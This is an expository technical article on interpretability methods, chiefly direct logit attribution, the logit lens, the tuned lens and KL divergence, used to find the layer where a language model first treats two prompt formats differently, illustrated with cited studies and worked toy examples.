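# Finding the Layer Where a Language Model First Distinguishes Two Prompt Formats: Logit Attribution and KL Divergence

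## Prompt formats and the path from tokens to a prediction

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It writes an answer by picking one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. A prompt usually contains a question along with a template, labels such as "Question" and "Answer", delimiters and, in chat systems, special markers for the start and end of each turn. Everything other than the question is the prompt's format. The same model can give different answers to the same question in two formats.

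A model's answer to "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" can depend on the prompt format. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested this question on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the question came first and "Answer:" followed it, the model correctly chose 9.8 in all of 1,000 runs. With "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the line below, it chose 9.11 in all of 1,000 runs. The official chat template also led to the wrong answer, in 95% of runs according to one passage of the paper and 100% according to another.

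Those counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Sandoval always took the model's most probable next token, so the runs in one format largely repeat a single computation. An appendix also prints the "Q:" and "A:" text as the simple format that works, which makes the record less clear. The failure is also narrow, since the model got three of the four other pairs of decimals right in both formats. Still, the case is small enough to study in detail. Llama-3.1-8B passes every prompt through 32 layers in sequence, and the case raises the question of which layer first treats the two formats differently.

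Researchers use two measurements to find the layer where a language model first distinguishes two prompt formats. Direct logit attribution splits the final prediction into each layer's contribution. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and researchers compute it between the two formats at each layer. Both measurements depend on how the model turns a prompt into a prediction.

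### How much the format matters

Format changes can be tiny. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) makes its test templates by editing a base template, for example by changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS", one colon to two, or "A." to "A)". In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 45.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's mean score was 69.3% and its worst was 33.0%, so a few bad characters probably account for most of its spread.

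Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four models the same questions in five wrappers. Accuracy differed between the best and worst wrapper by an average of 0.763 for Phi-4 and 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B. When the wrapper required strict JSON, a machine-readable notation, Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its replies with a code-block marker, and the scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of them, so Phi-4's accuracy with that wrapper doesn't show whether it knew the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used a second language model to judge answers instead of rigid matching, found much less variation between templates, and concluded that most of the sensitivity in earlier work was an artifact of scoring.

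Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, avoided the parsing problem by working with logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and used regression to measure how much of the variation in the logit came from the template and how much from the question. The template explained more of the variation in nine of the eleven models, all but the two smallest versions of GPT-2. All eleven were small, with at most four billion parameters, and several were years old.

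The evidence for larger recent models is mixed. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 83 of 154 contract clauses correctly with a prompt that included question-and-answer examples, and 143 with a plainer prompt that left them out. Removing the examples changed the content as well as the format, so the difference overstates the effect of format alone. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.75% with definitions in prose and 82.50% with the same definitions in a JSON block. Format effects in current models range from negligible to large, and researchers can't assume either in advance.

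### From tokens to probabilities

The models are transformers. The description here follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), and the sizes for Llama's 8B model come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. The format reaches the model only as extra or different tokens around those of the question. The model also generates its reply one token at a time. Sandoval treats "9" as the first token of the answer "9.8", but "9.11" also starts with "9", so the first token of a reply may not show which number the model will give.

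Next, the model looks up each token in an embedding table and gets a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The same token always gets the same vector from the table. From then on, each position in the prompt has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

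A layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the stream at that position, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the head converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, maps it to the width of the stream and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. The second sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers and adds it to the stream.

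Write $h^0$ for the embedding at some position, and $a^\ell$ and $m^\ell$ for what the attention and MLP sublayers of layer $\ell$ add there. After all $L$ layers the stream holds

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a^\ell + m^\ell\right).$$

The final vector is a plain sum, with one term from each component that added to it. Later terms depend on earlier ones because every sublayer computes its output from the sum so far.

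To predict the next token, the model uses the final vector at the last position only. It rescales this vector in a normalisation step; Llama models divide it by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each entry by a learned weight. (The same kind of step precedes every sublayer.) The unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, then turns the vector into one logit $z_v$ for each token $v$. Finally the softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

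$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If only two tokens existed, with logits 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. This matters for the regression by Liu and Chu, because a template that raised the logits of all the answer options equally would explain much of the variation in any one logit without changing the choice among the options.

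Of all these operations, only attention moves information from one position to another. Normalisation and the MLP handle each position separately. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that if no chain of attention weights leads from an earlier token to a later position, a small change in the token's embedding has no effect on the vector at that position. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions. In an ordinary transformer, the wrapping of a prompt can affect the prediction after the final colon only through attention, unless the wrapping changes that last token itself.

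Papers number layers differently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) starts at 1, as in the sum above, and leaves 0 for the embedding. Sandoval apparently starts at 0, since the tables for a 32-layer model describe "Layer 31" as output, which makes "Layer 10" the eleventh layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33 layers for the same model, probably because it counts the embedding as one. From here on, each layer number is the one its source gives, so a difference of one between two studies may come only from the numbering.

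### Why the formats differ from the first attention sublayer on

Both of Sandoval's plain formats end in a colon. If the tokenizer makes that colon its own token in both, the last position starts from the same row of the embedding table. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the stream at the last position in the two formats. Then $h^0 = h'^0$ before the first layer.

In the first attention sublayer, each head computes its query from this shared vector. The keys and values, though, come from the whole prompt, and the prompts contain different tokens before the colon: "A" in one, "Answer" in the other, and a "Q:" at the start of only one of them. The weighted sums therefore run over different vectors. Since the starting vectors cancel, the difference in the stream right after this sublayer is just the difference between what attention added:

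$$(h^0 + a^1) - (h'^0 + a'^1) = a^1 - a'^1.$$

A toy case with two-number vectors, one head and no normalisation illustrates this step. Suppose the colon's vector is (1, 0) in both formats. The head puts weight 0.75 on the colon and 0.25 on the token before it, and passes vectors on unchanged. If the earlier token's vector is (0, 2) in one format and (0, −1) in the other, the head outputs (0.75, 0.5) and (0.75, −0.25). Adding these to (1, 0) gives (1.75, 0.5) and (1.75, −0.25), so the colon's vectors now differ by 0.75 in the second number. If the unembedding used only the first number, the logits would still be identical, and the difference would not affect the prediction unless a later layer acted on it.

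*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that accidental exact matches, like the one that might occur between the two weighted sums, essentially never happen at the last layer. For a standard transformer with random initial weights and any finite amount of ordinary training, two different prompts lead to different final vectors at the last position with probability one. The paper also measures the distances at several depths. One test took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". All the prompts therefore shared their last token, and they all led to the prediction "dog", but the vectors at the last position differed for every pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 0.046 apart at layer 1, 0.733 apart halfway up and 6.227 apart at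 the last layer. (Layer 1 here has to mean the output of the first layer, since the distance before it would be zero.)

The exact starting point depends on the prompts and the model. Sandoval's chat template ends in line breaks instead of a colon, so it differs from the other two formats in the embedding, before any layer has run. Llama encodes position by rotating queries and keys inside attention. Other models add a position vector to the embedding, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their* (2025) describes. In those models, the same colon has the same initial vector only if it is at the same position in both prompts. Some models also limit certain attention layers to a window of recent tokens. If the formats differ only in tokens before that window, the difference needs more than one layer to reach the last position.

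Strictly speaking, a transformer distinguishes two formats almost as soon as it starts computing, so a nonzero difference at layer 1 shows little more than that the prompts were different. Looking for the first layer where the difference is large requires choosing a threshold, because the difference can grow gradually. When Liu and Chu tracked the distance between the vectors of two equivalent prompts through Llama-3.2-3B, it rose steadily from near 0 to about 70. Part of that rise may come from the vectors getting longer, as they tend to when layers add terms to them, since two long vectors are further apart than two short ones at the same angle.

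Which difference should count is still an open question. It could be one that shifts the probabilities of the candidate answers, or one whose removal changes the model's answer. The choice matters a lot even for a single question. On 9.8 versus 9.11, Sandoval used four methods and got four different layers, ranging from layer 6 to layer 25.

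## Direct logit attribution: dividing a prediction among the layers

Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides a model's final score for an answer into the amounts that the embedding and each layer added to it. Comparing these amounts for the same question in two formats shows which layers add more to the answer's score in one format than in the other. A layer can move the two formats' vectors far apart without producing a difference in DLA if the movement doesn't affect the candidate answers' logits.

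### The decomposition

The derivation starts from the final vector $h^L$ at the last position, the sum of the embedding $h^0$ and all the sublayer outputs $a^\ell$ and $m^\ell$. Llama's final normalisation divides it by its root mean square,

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (h^L_i)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. Write $\gamma$ for the learned weights, or gains, that then multiply the entries, and $u_v$ for the unembedding column of token $v$. The logit of $v$ is the dot product of $u_v$ with the normalised vector. Multiplying the column by the gains, instead of the stream, gives the same number, so

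$$z_v = \frac{w_v \cdot h^L}{\rho}, \qquad w_v = \gamma \odot u_v,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, which gives

$$z_v = \frac{w_v \cdot h^0}{\rho} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{w_v \cdot (a^\ell + m^\ell)}{\rho}.$$

The term for layer $\ell$ is that layer's direct contribution to the logit. Attention's output is a sum over heads, so the same step also gives one term per head.

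The margin between two answers $y$ and $y'$ is $z_y - z_{y'}$. It splits in the same way, with $w = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$ in place of $w_v$. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, state the result as a proposition. With $a_i$ for the output of head $i$, the margin is

$$M = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(w \cdot h^0 + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_\ell w \cdot m^\ell\right).$$

Everything in this formula is linear except $\rho$, which depends on the whole final vector. DLA treats $\rho$ as a constant, using the value the model computed on the prompt. With that value the equation is exact, so researchers use it to check their code. Gao and Gao recomputed the margin on every prompt from the recorded outputs and differed from the model's own margin by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B (a nat is one unit of a logit). In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen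 and colleagues (2026) ran DLA on Qwen3.5-2B for a prompt about an unchecked source, with "verify" and "assume" as the competing next words. The contributions added up to 0.04 more than the exact margin of 4.31. Because the equation is exact, rounding in low-precision arithmetic probably explains errors of this size. A small error shows that the code recorded every output correctly, but not that each layer got the right share, because many different divisions have the same total.

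GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, but this step is linear, so DLA still works. Gemma 4 passes each logit $z$ through the function $30\tanh(z/30)$, which flattens large values, and DLA can divide only the logit before this step.

The idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who studied small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. They computed the "logit effect" of a single head by multiplying its output by the unembedding, and left out normalisation, which they treated as a variable scaling. They noted that the embedding's term can reflect only which tokens tend to follow the current one, since it contains no information from other positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied the approach to GPT-2 small, a pretrained model with 12 layers, and used a margin as its measure.

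### Why researchers prefer margins to single logits

A layer that adds 5 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary changes no probabilities, but DLA on a single logit gives that layer a contribution of 5. DLA on the margin $z_y - z_{y'}$ gives it a contribution of 0, because the two fives cancel. The margin also equals $\log\left(p(y)/p(y')\right)$, so a margin of 2 means that $y$ is about seven times as probable as $y'$.

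Another way to remove a shared shift is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from the logit of the correct answer, as *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) does. This doesn't require choosing a competing answer, which helps when a question has many plausible wrong answers.

A margin leaves out whatever the two answers have in common. *Interpretability in the Wild* gave GPT-2 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Chughtai and colleagues point out that this isolates how the model picks between the names and ignores how it comes to predict a name at all. The omission can be serious when comparing formats. The margin between two answer options could be the same with and without Mehta's request for strict JSON, even though Phi-4's first token was usually neither option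 when the prompt included that request.

If "9.8" and "9.11" share their first token, their margin at that token is zero by definition. Comparing them requires measuring the margin at the first token where they differ, with the shared beginning included in the prompt.

### Two formats worked through

Suppose a model has four layers and gets the same question in formats A and B. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. These are the direct contributions:

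| Source | Format A | Format B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Layer 3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 3.4 |
| Layer 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |

The model answers correctly in format A and wrongly in format B. If these two answers were the only possible tokens, the right one would have a probability of 0.92 in A and 0.27 in B. The two margins differ by 3.5, and the last column shows how much each layer contributes to that difference.

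Layer 1 is the first layer with any difference, but its difference of 0.1 is only 3% of the gap. A rule that accepts any nonzero difference would pick layer 1 in almost every real model.

With a threshold of 0.5 on the size of the difference, the formats first diverge at layer 2. But the difference has the wrong sign to explain B's failure, because layer 2 adds 1.3 to the right answer's lead in format B and only 0.3 in format A. Without the contributions of layers 3 and 4, B would have had the larger margin, 1.4 against 0.5. A plot of absolute differences would show the divergence at layer 2 but not that it favors B.

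The largest difference, 3.4, is at layer 3, where the contributions have opposite signs in the two formats. It equals 97% of the net gap, partly because the differences at layers 2 and 4 cancel each other. The absolute differences across all layers sum to 5.5, and layer 3 accounts for 62% of that.

So the same table gives layer 1, layer 2 or layer 3, depending on the rule. It also doesn't show why layer 3 wrote −1.9 in format B. Layer 3 may have been undoing the 1.3 that layer 2 wrote there, or computing something unrelated.

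Cancellation can also happen inside a layer. In the "verify" and "assume" example, the final layer contributed 0.7 to the margin. He and colleagues split this contribution into features they had learned from the unembedding, each shared by a group of related tokens. Features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5, but features for "assume" and similar verbs, along with some others, offset most of it. A layer whose contribution differs little between formats may therefore contain large changes that cancel out.

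### What the frozen normalisation hides

Treating $\rho$ as a constant makes the contributions add up, but $\rho$ measures the size of the vector that DLA splits among the layers, so every layer that writes to the stream can change $\rho$.

DLA can credit a layer with part of the margin even when the layer leaves the margin unchanged. Suppose the stream has two numbers, with $w = (5, 0)$, and is $(1, 7)$ before the last layer. Its root mean square is 5, so a reading at this point would give a margin of $5 \times 1 / 5 = 1$. The last layer adds another $(1, 7)$, which doubles the stream to $(2, 14)$ and its root mean square to 10, so the margin is still 1. With the scale frozen at its final value of 10, DLA nevertheless gives the layer $5 \times 1 / 10 = 0.5$, half of the margin.

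The opposite error occurs when a layer changes the margin but is assigned a contribution of zero. Suppose the stream is $(7, 1)$, with a root mean square of 5 and a margin of 7. If the last layer adds $(0, 6)$, the stream becomes $(7, 7)$, with a root mean square of 7 and a margin of 5. The layer has lowered the margin by 2, but its contribution is zero because its output has no component along $w$. The earlier layers' contributions all shrink instead, because they are now divided by 7 rather than 5.

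Researchers comparing formats also have to deal with two different scales. Suppose a layer writes exactly the same vector in both formats, with $w \cdot (a^\ell + m^\ell) = 10$, and $\rho$ is 4 in format A and 5 in format B. The contributions are then 2.5 and 2.0, so the layer seems to separate the formats by 0.5 even though it wrote the same vector in both. Even the embedding of a shared final colon can appear to distinguish the formats this way. Chughtai and colleagues noticed that the size of the stream affected contributions in Pythia-2.8B, but described the variation between prompts as slight. However, their prompts were short statements built on a few patterns, which are much more alike than a bare question and a full chat template.

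A short identity separates the two sources of difference. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be a layer's dot products with $w$ before scaling, and let $s_A = 1/\rho_A$ and $s_B = 1/\rho_B$. With bars for the averages over the two formats,

$$s_A c_A - s_B c_B = \bar{s}\,(c_A - c_B) + \bar{c}\,(s_A - s_B).$$

The term with $c_A - c_B$ comes from the layer's output, and the term with $s_A - s_B$ comes from the scale. In the example, the scale accounts for the entire difference of 0.5.

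Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, measured how much credit a frozen scale can misassign. They studied video classifiers that process frames with state-space layers instead of attention. But the last step has the same form as Llama's: divide by the root mean square, multiply by gains, and take a dot product with one vector per class. The algebra therefore also applies to language models, but the percentages may differ.

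Under this kind of normalisation, the logit depends on the direction of the stream and not on its length. If $r$ is the stream, $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and $g(r)$ is the logit without its constant offset, then a small change in the stream affects the logit through the gradient

$$\nabla g(r) = \frac{w - (w \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}}{\rho}.$$

The subtraction removes the part of $w$ that points along the stream, which credits a layer for stretching the stream. In the video models, this part had 32–44% of the length of $w$. Its length is proportional to the logit, which is another reason to work with margins. If the last layer stretches the stream by a tenth, DLA assigns it one eleventh of the score being divided, which is about 1.8 for a logit of 20 but only about 0.05 for a margin of 0.5.

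Replacing $w$ with the gradient at the final state would not be enough. A gradient describes tiny changes, and these changes are large: one block of the video network typically moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. With this replacement, the contributions added up to only 24–35% of the original total. Trędowicz and colleagues instead average the gradient along the straight line from the stream before a block, $r^{\ell-1}$, to the stream after it, $r^{\ell} = r^{\ell-1} + m$, where $m$ is the block's whole output:

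$$\bar{g}^{\,\ell} = \int_0^1 \nabla g\left(r^{\ell-1} + s\,m\right) ds, \qquad \bar{g}^{\,\ell} \cdot m = g(r^\ell) - g(r^{\ell-1}).$$

Each block's contribution is now the change in score from before the block to after it, with the stream passed through the final normalisation both times. In the two toy cases, the layer that only stretched the stream contributes 0, and the layer that lowered the margin contributes −2. The contributions sum to the final score minus the score of the embedding alone. When two formats end in the same token, the embedding's score is the same in both and cancels when they are compared.

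Subtracting each reading from the next would be enough to get these totals for whole layers. The averaged direction is useful for dividing a layer's contribution further, among heads or tokens, because a dot product with a fixed vector splits into a sum over those parts. A drawback of the method is that it scores an early layer by its effect on a reading of a partly computed stream, and the model never computes that reading.

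The correction helped slightly. The test ranked pieces of a video by their contribution, restored or removed the highest-ranked ones first, and scored how quickly the prediction recovered or collapsed. On Kinetics-400, a collection of human action clips, the score was 0.414 with the plain readout vector, 0.439 with the gradient at the end and 0.452 with the averaged gradient. On a second collection, the corresponding scores were 0.373, 0.384 and 0.390. When the test ranked whole frames instead of pieces of frames, the averaged gradient did no better than the plain vector on the second collection.

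### Direct and indirect effect

DLA measures only a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logits. It leaves out the indirect effect, which is any change the component makes to the logits through later components.

The toy case with the shared colon shows how much a layer's direct and indirect effects can differ. After the first layer, the colon's vector was (1.75, 0.5) in one format and (1.75, −0.25) in the other, and the unembedding used only the first number. If a second layer now adds four times the second number to the first, it adds 2 in one format and −1 in the other, so the logits differ by 3. DLA assigns this whole difference to layer 2. But layer 2 applied the same rule in both formats, so the difference came from layer 1. Replacing layer 1's output in one format with its output in the other would remove the difference, so layer 1 has an indirect effect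 of 3, although its direct effect is 0.

This limit comes from the definition of DLA, so better treatment of the normalisation would not remove it. DLA always credits the component that last wrote a quantity into the answer's direction, even if another component computed it. The same convention makes the contributions add up to the whole difference. In the toy case, removing either layer would remove the whole difference of 3, so a method that credited each layer with everything that depends on it would assign a total of 6.

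*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to separate direct from indirect effects. The technique measures a head's direct effect by replacing the head's output only along the route to the logits. In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the last layers stood out. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) caused a large drop in the margin, so these heads had been increasing the margin in favor of the right name. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the margin, so these heads had been reducing it. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes an indirect effect as one that passes through another head. On that wording, influence that passes through a later MLP but no later head isn't indirect, but DLA still excludes it from the head's contribution.

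DLA also measures only what components write at the last position. Most of a prompt's wrapping comes earlier, and DLA doesn't count what the model computes there until a head moves it to the last position. Chughtai and colleagues partly got around this by splitting each head's contribution among the tokens it attends to, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They called a head a subject head if the tokens naming the subject contributed more than ten times as much through it as the tokens naming the relation. Some of these heads raised the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the correct answer was a country.

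The same split could show how much of a head's contribution comes from a label like "Q:" and how much comes from the words of the question. But a token's vector in a middle layer also holds information that earlier layers moved there from other tokens, so a contribution that seems to come from "A:" might have started in the question. Chughtai and colleagues warn that the split may mislead in longer prompts for this reason.

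In one small experiment, DLA and an intervention gave complementary results. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string, with examples in the prompt showing which. In the models that had practised both tasks equally throughout training and learned them, DLA attributed to layer 2's attention a large contribution to the right answer on both tasks. The researchers then ran the models on prompts whose examples showed the wrong rule, and replaced single inputs with their values from a run whose examples showed the right one. Replacing the vectors from which layer 2's attention computes its keys fully recovered both tasks. Those vectors already exist when layer 2 starts, so the information that decided between the tasks was present before layer 2 wrote the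 answer.

Bruijns and colleagues also found a case where DLA predicted the effect of removing a component. Models trained at first mostly on one task divided the work differently. DLA attributed copying the first token mainly to layer 2's attention and copying the last token mainly to layer 2's MLP. Replacing the attention output with its average cut accuracy on the first-token task to 2.06% but left accuracy on the last-token task at 99.1%. This agreement is not surprising in a two-layer model, because only layer 2's MLP comes after layer 2's attention.

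### The same prediction, counted and traced

Gao and Gao applied both attribution methods to one behaviour in a larger model. Their prompts list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant remarks and "bar" for complaints, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. Their main model is Qwen3-4B, whose 36 layers they number from 0 to 35. According to the paper, upper-layer heads called readers attend to the labels and retrieve the one that fits the new sentence. Other heads in the last six layers, called copiers, then write the retrieved information into the logits.

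With twelve examples in the prompt, the margin for the right label averaged 0.68 nats. Attention in layers 30–35 directly contributed 0.66 nats, attention in layers 21–29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. Gao and Gao then replaced the final sentence with one from the other class, which lowered the margin for the original label by 1.33 nats. A comparison between formats has the same structure, with two prompts, two margins and a gap to divide among the layers.

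Direct accounting attributes 84% of the change in the margin to layers 30–35. Their attention heads moved the margin by −1.12, the readers moved it by −0.36, and the late MLPs moved it back by 0.25. Gao and Gao also traced the change with what they call handoffs, in which they take an activation from one prompt's run, put it into the other prompt's run at the same position, and let the rest of the model continue from there. Handing over the attention outputs of layers 21–29 moved the margin by −1.10, or 83% of the change. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the methods count the same change at two points on its way to the output.

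Two heads in layers 22 and 23 are an extreme case because they affected the margin almost entirely through later components. Transferring only their outputs moved the margin by −0.53, or 40% of the gap, while transferring those of random pairs of heads from the same layers moved it by less than 0.05. When Gao and Gao also held the later attention queries and MLPs at their original values, the effect shrank to −0.01, so DLA alone would have given no reason to look at these two heads.

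DLA has no terms for some of the computation that affects the prediction. About twenty heads in layers 10–23 write the class of each example sentence into the vector at its label, far from the last position. In a test with six examples, changing the class of one sentence while keeping its label moved the margin by −2.87. Copying only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21–29 from the changed prompt into the original run moved it by −2.35.

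The direct contributions were spread over many heads. In Qwen3-4B, 14 of the 1,152 heads accounted for half of the change and 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3-3B, 8 of the 576 heads accounted for half and 45 for 80%. No single head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts needs at least four, because one head's contribution can go from +0.2 to −0.2. A gap between two formats may be spread out in the same way, in which case even the largest layer contribution in the table would be the sum of many small ones.

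Gao and Gao used these contributions to predict that removing the seven copier heads with the largest ones would lower the 0.68 margin by 0.3 to 0.5. The measured drop was 0.16, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. They count this as weak support, but even that overstates the evidence, because the interval includes zero. Later components can respond to the removal, and DLA does not account for this.

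The gap between the two accounts depends on the model. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers with those from a prompt containing a sentence of the other class, then repeated the replacement while holding the inputs of the last six layers fixed. In Qwen, about a third of the readers' effect survived, which means that share went directly to the logits and the rest ran through late attention heads and MLPs. The direct share was 37% in SmolLM3, and in Llama-3.2-3B the whole effect was direct. Although the readers do the same job in all three models, DLA would attribute all of their effect to their own layers only in Llama.

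## Reading a prediction out of a middle layer

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, but a middle layer of a language model doesn't produce one, because the model computes probabilities only from its final vector. To compare two formats at, say, layer 10, researchers first have to convert each format's vector into a distribution over the vocabulary, using a fixed rule called a lens. The choice of lens affects how far apart the formats seem at a given layer and the layer where they first seem to diverge.

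### The logit lens

The simplest lens skips the remaining layers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the vector after each layer of GPT-2 and applied the model's own final step to it, as if the network ended there. In the notation used for DLA, the score of token $v$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$z_v^\ell = \frac{w_v \cdot h^\ell}{\rho(h^\ell)},$$

where $\rho(h^\ell)$ is the root mean square of the stream at that layer. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. At the last layer the result is the model's actual prediction.

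In GPT-2, the readings from early layers were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at an earlier layer and the correct "oregressive" at a later one. The post also used KL divergence, but to compare each layer's reading with the model's final prediction, not two prompts with each other.

The logit lens and DLA rely on the same dot products. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) explains that DLA reads what a single component adds, while the logit lens reads the running total. The DLA contributions of the embedding and layers 1 to $\ell$ sum to $w_v \cdot h^\ell / \rho(h^L)$, which divides by the scale of the final stream, while the lens divides by the scale at layer $\ell$. The DLA sum and the lens agree exactly only if the two scales are equal.

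The four-layer example from the DLA discussion shows how much this can matter. Suppose the stream's scale is the same in both formats and grows from 1 after the first layer to 10 after the last. The table gives the margin in format A minus the margin in format B.

| After layer | Scale | Running total of DLA | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.9 | −2.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
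| 4 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

After layer 1, the lens shows a difference ten times as large as DLA does because it divides by a scale ten times smaller. With a threshold of 0.5, the formats diverge at layer 1 under the lens and at layer 2 under DLA's running total. Both results are correct, because the lens measures the difference the model would produce if it stopped after layer 1, while DLA measures the part of the final difference already in the stream by then.

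Subtracting one lens reading from the next therefore gives the layer totals of Trędowicz and colleagues rather than DLA's contributions. When Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from prompts, changes in the final scale had only a small effect on the margin. But that result concerns two prompts at the last layer, and the scale can change much more between an early layer and a late one.

### Why early readings can mislead

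The logit lens works only if a middle layer stores information in the directions that the unembedding reads. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the unembedding receives only final vectors. The original post gave two reasons to expect it anyway. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction stays the same unless a layer changes it, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model could instead rotate the vector at every layer, which would preserve all the information and make the readings meaningless.

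In the toy case with the shared colon, the formats differed after layer 1 only in the second number, which the unembedding doesn't use. Layer 2 then carried that difference into the first number, where the logit lens could read it. Without normalisation, the lens gives identical readings for the two formats after layer 1 and readings that differ by 3 after layer 2. A researcher using this lens would conclude that the formats diverge at layer 2, even though they already differed after layer 1.

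Several studies have found similar delays in real models by comparing the logit lens with probes, which are small models trained to recover a particular quantity from a vector. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), probes recovered digits of a sum with over 80% accuracy from about layer 24, but the logit lens recovered little before layer 30. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of counting, probes predicted the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$) from vectors averaged over the counted items, while the logit lens was right at most 23.4% of the time on the same vectors. The lens reached 41.6% at the position where the model gives its answer.

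The gap can start very early. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a small neural network given the layer 2 vector from one Llama base model ranked the right answer among its top ten predictions 39.6% of the time, 27 points above a control. The logit lens's top ten included the right answer 5.6% of the time at its best layer. A probe like this network may pick up information that the model never uses, so these results don't prove that the model was already using the answer, but they show that the logit lens can miss information for many layers.

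### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes failures of the logit lens in several models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the paper's example text.

The lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and computed the KL divergence from the model's averaged final probabilities. This divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits by the same measure. They also compared the covariance of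 the vectors, or how their entries vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. The covariances were less similar the further apart two layers were, as one would expect if features change direction with depth.

Their tuned lens corrects for this with one affine map per layer, which is a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h^\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^\ell + b_\ell).$$

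The matrix can rotate a layer's directions into the ones the unembedding uses. The constant approximates what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The researchers kept the language model fixed and trained each map to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better.

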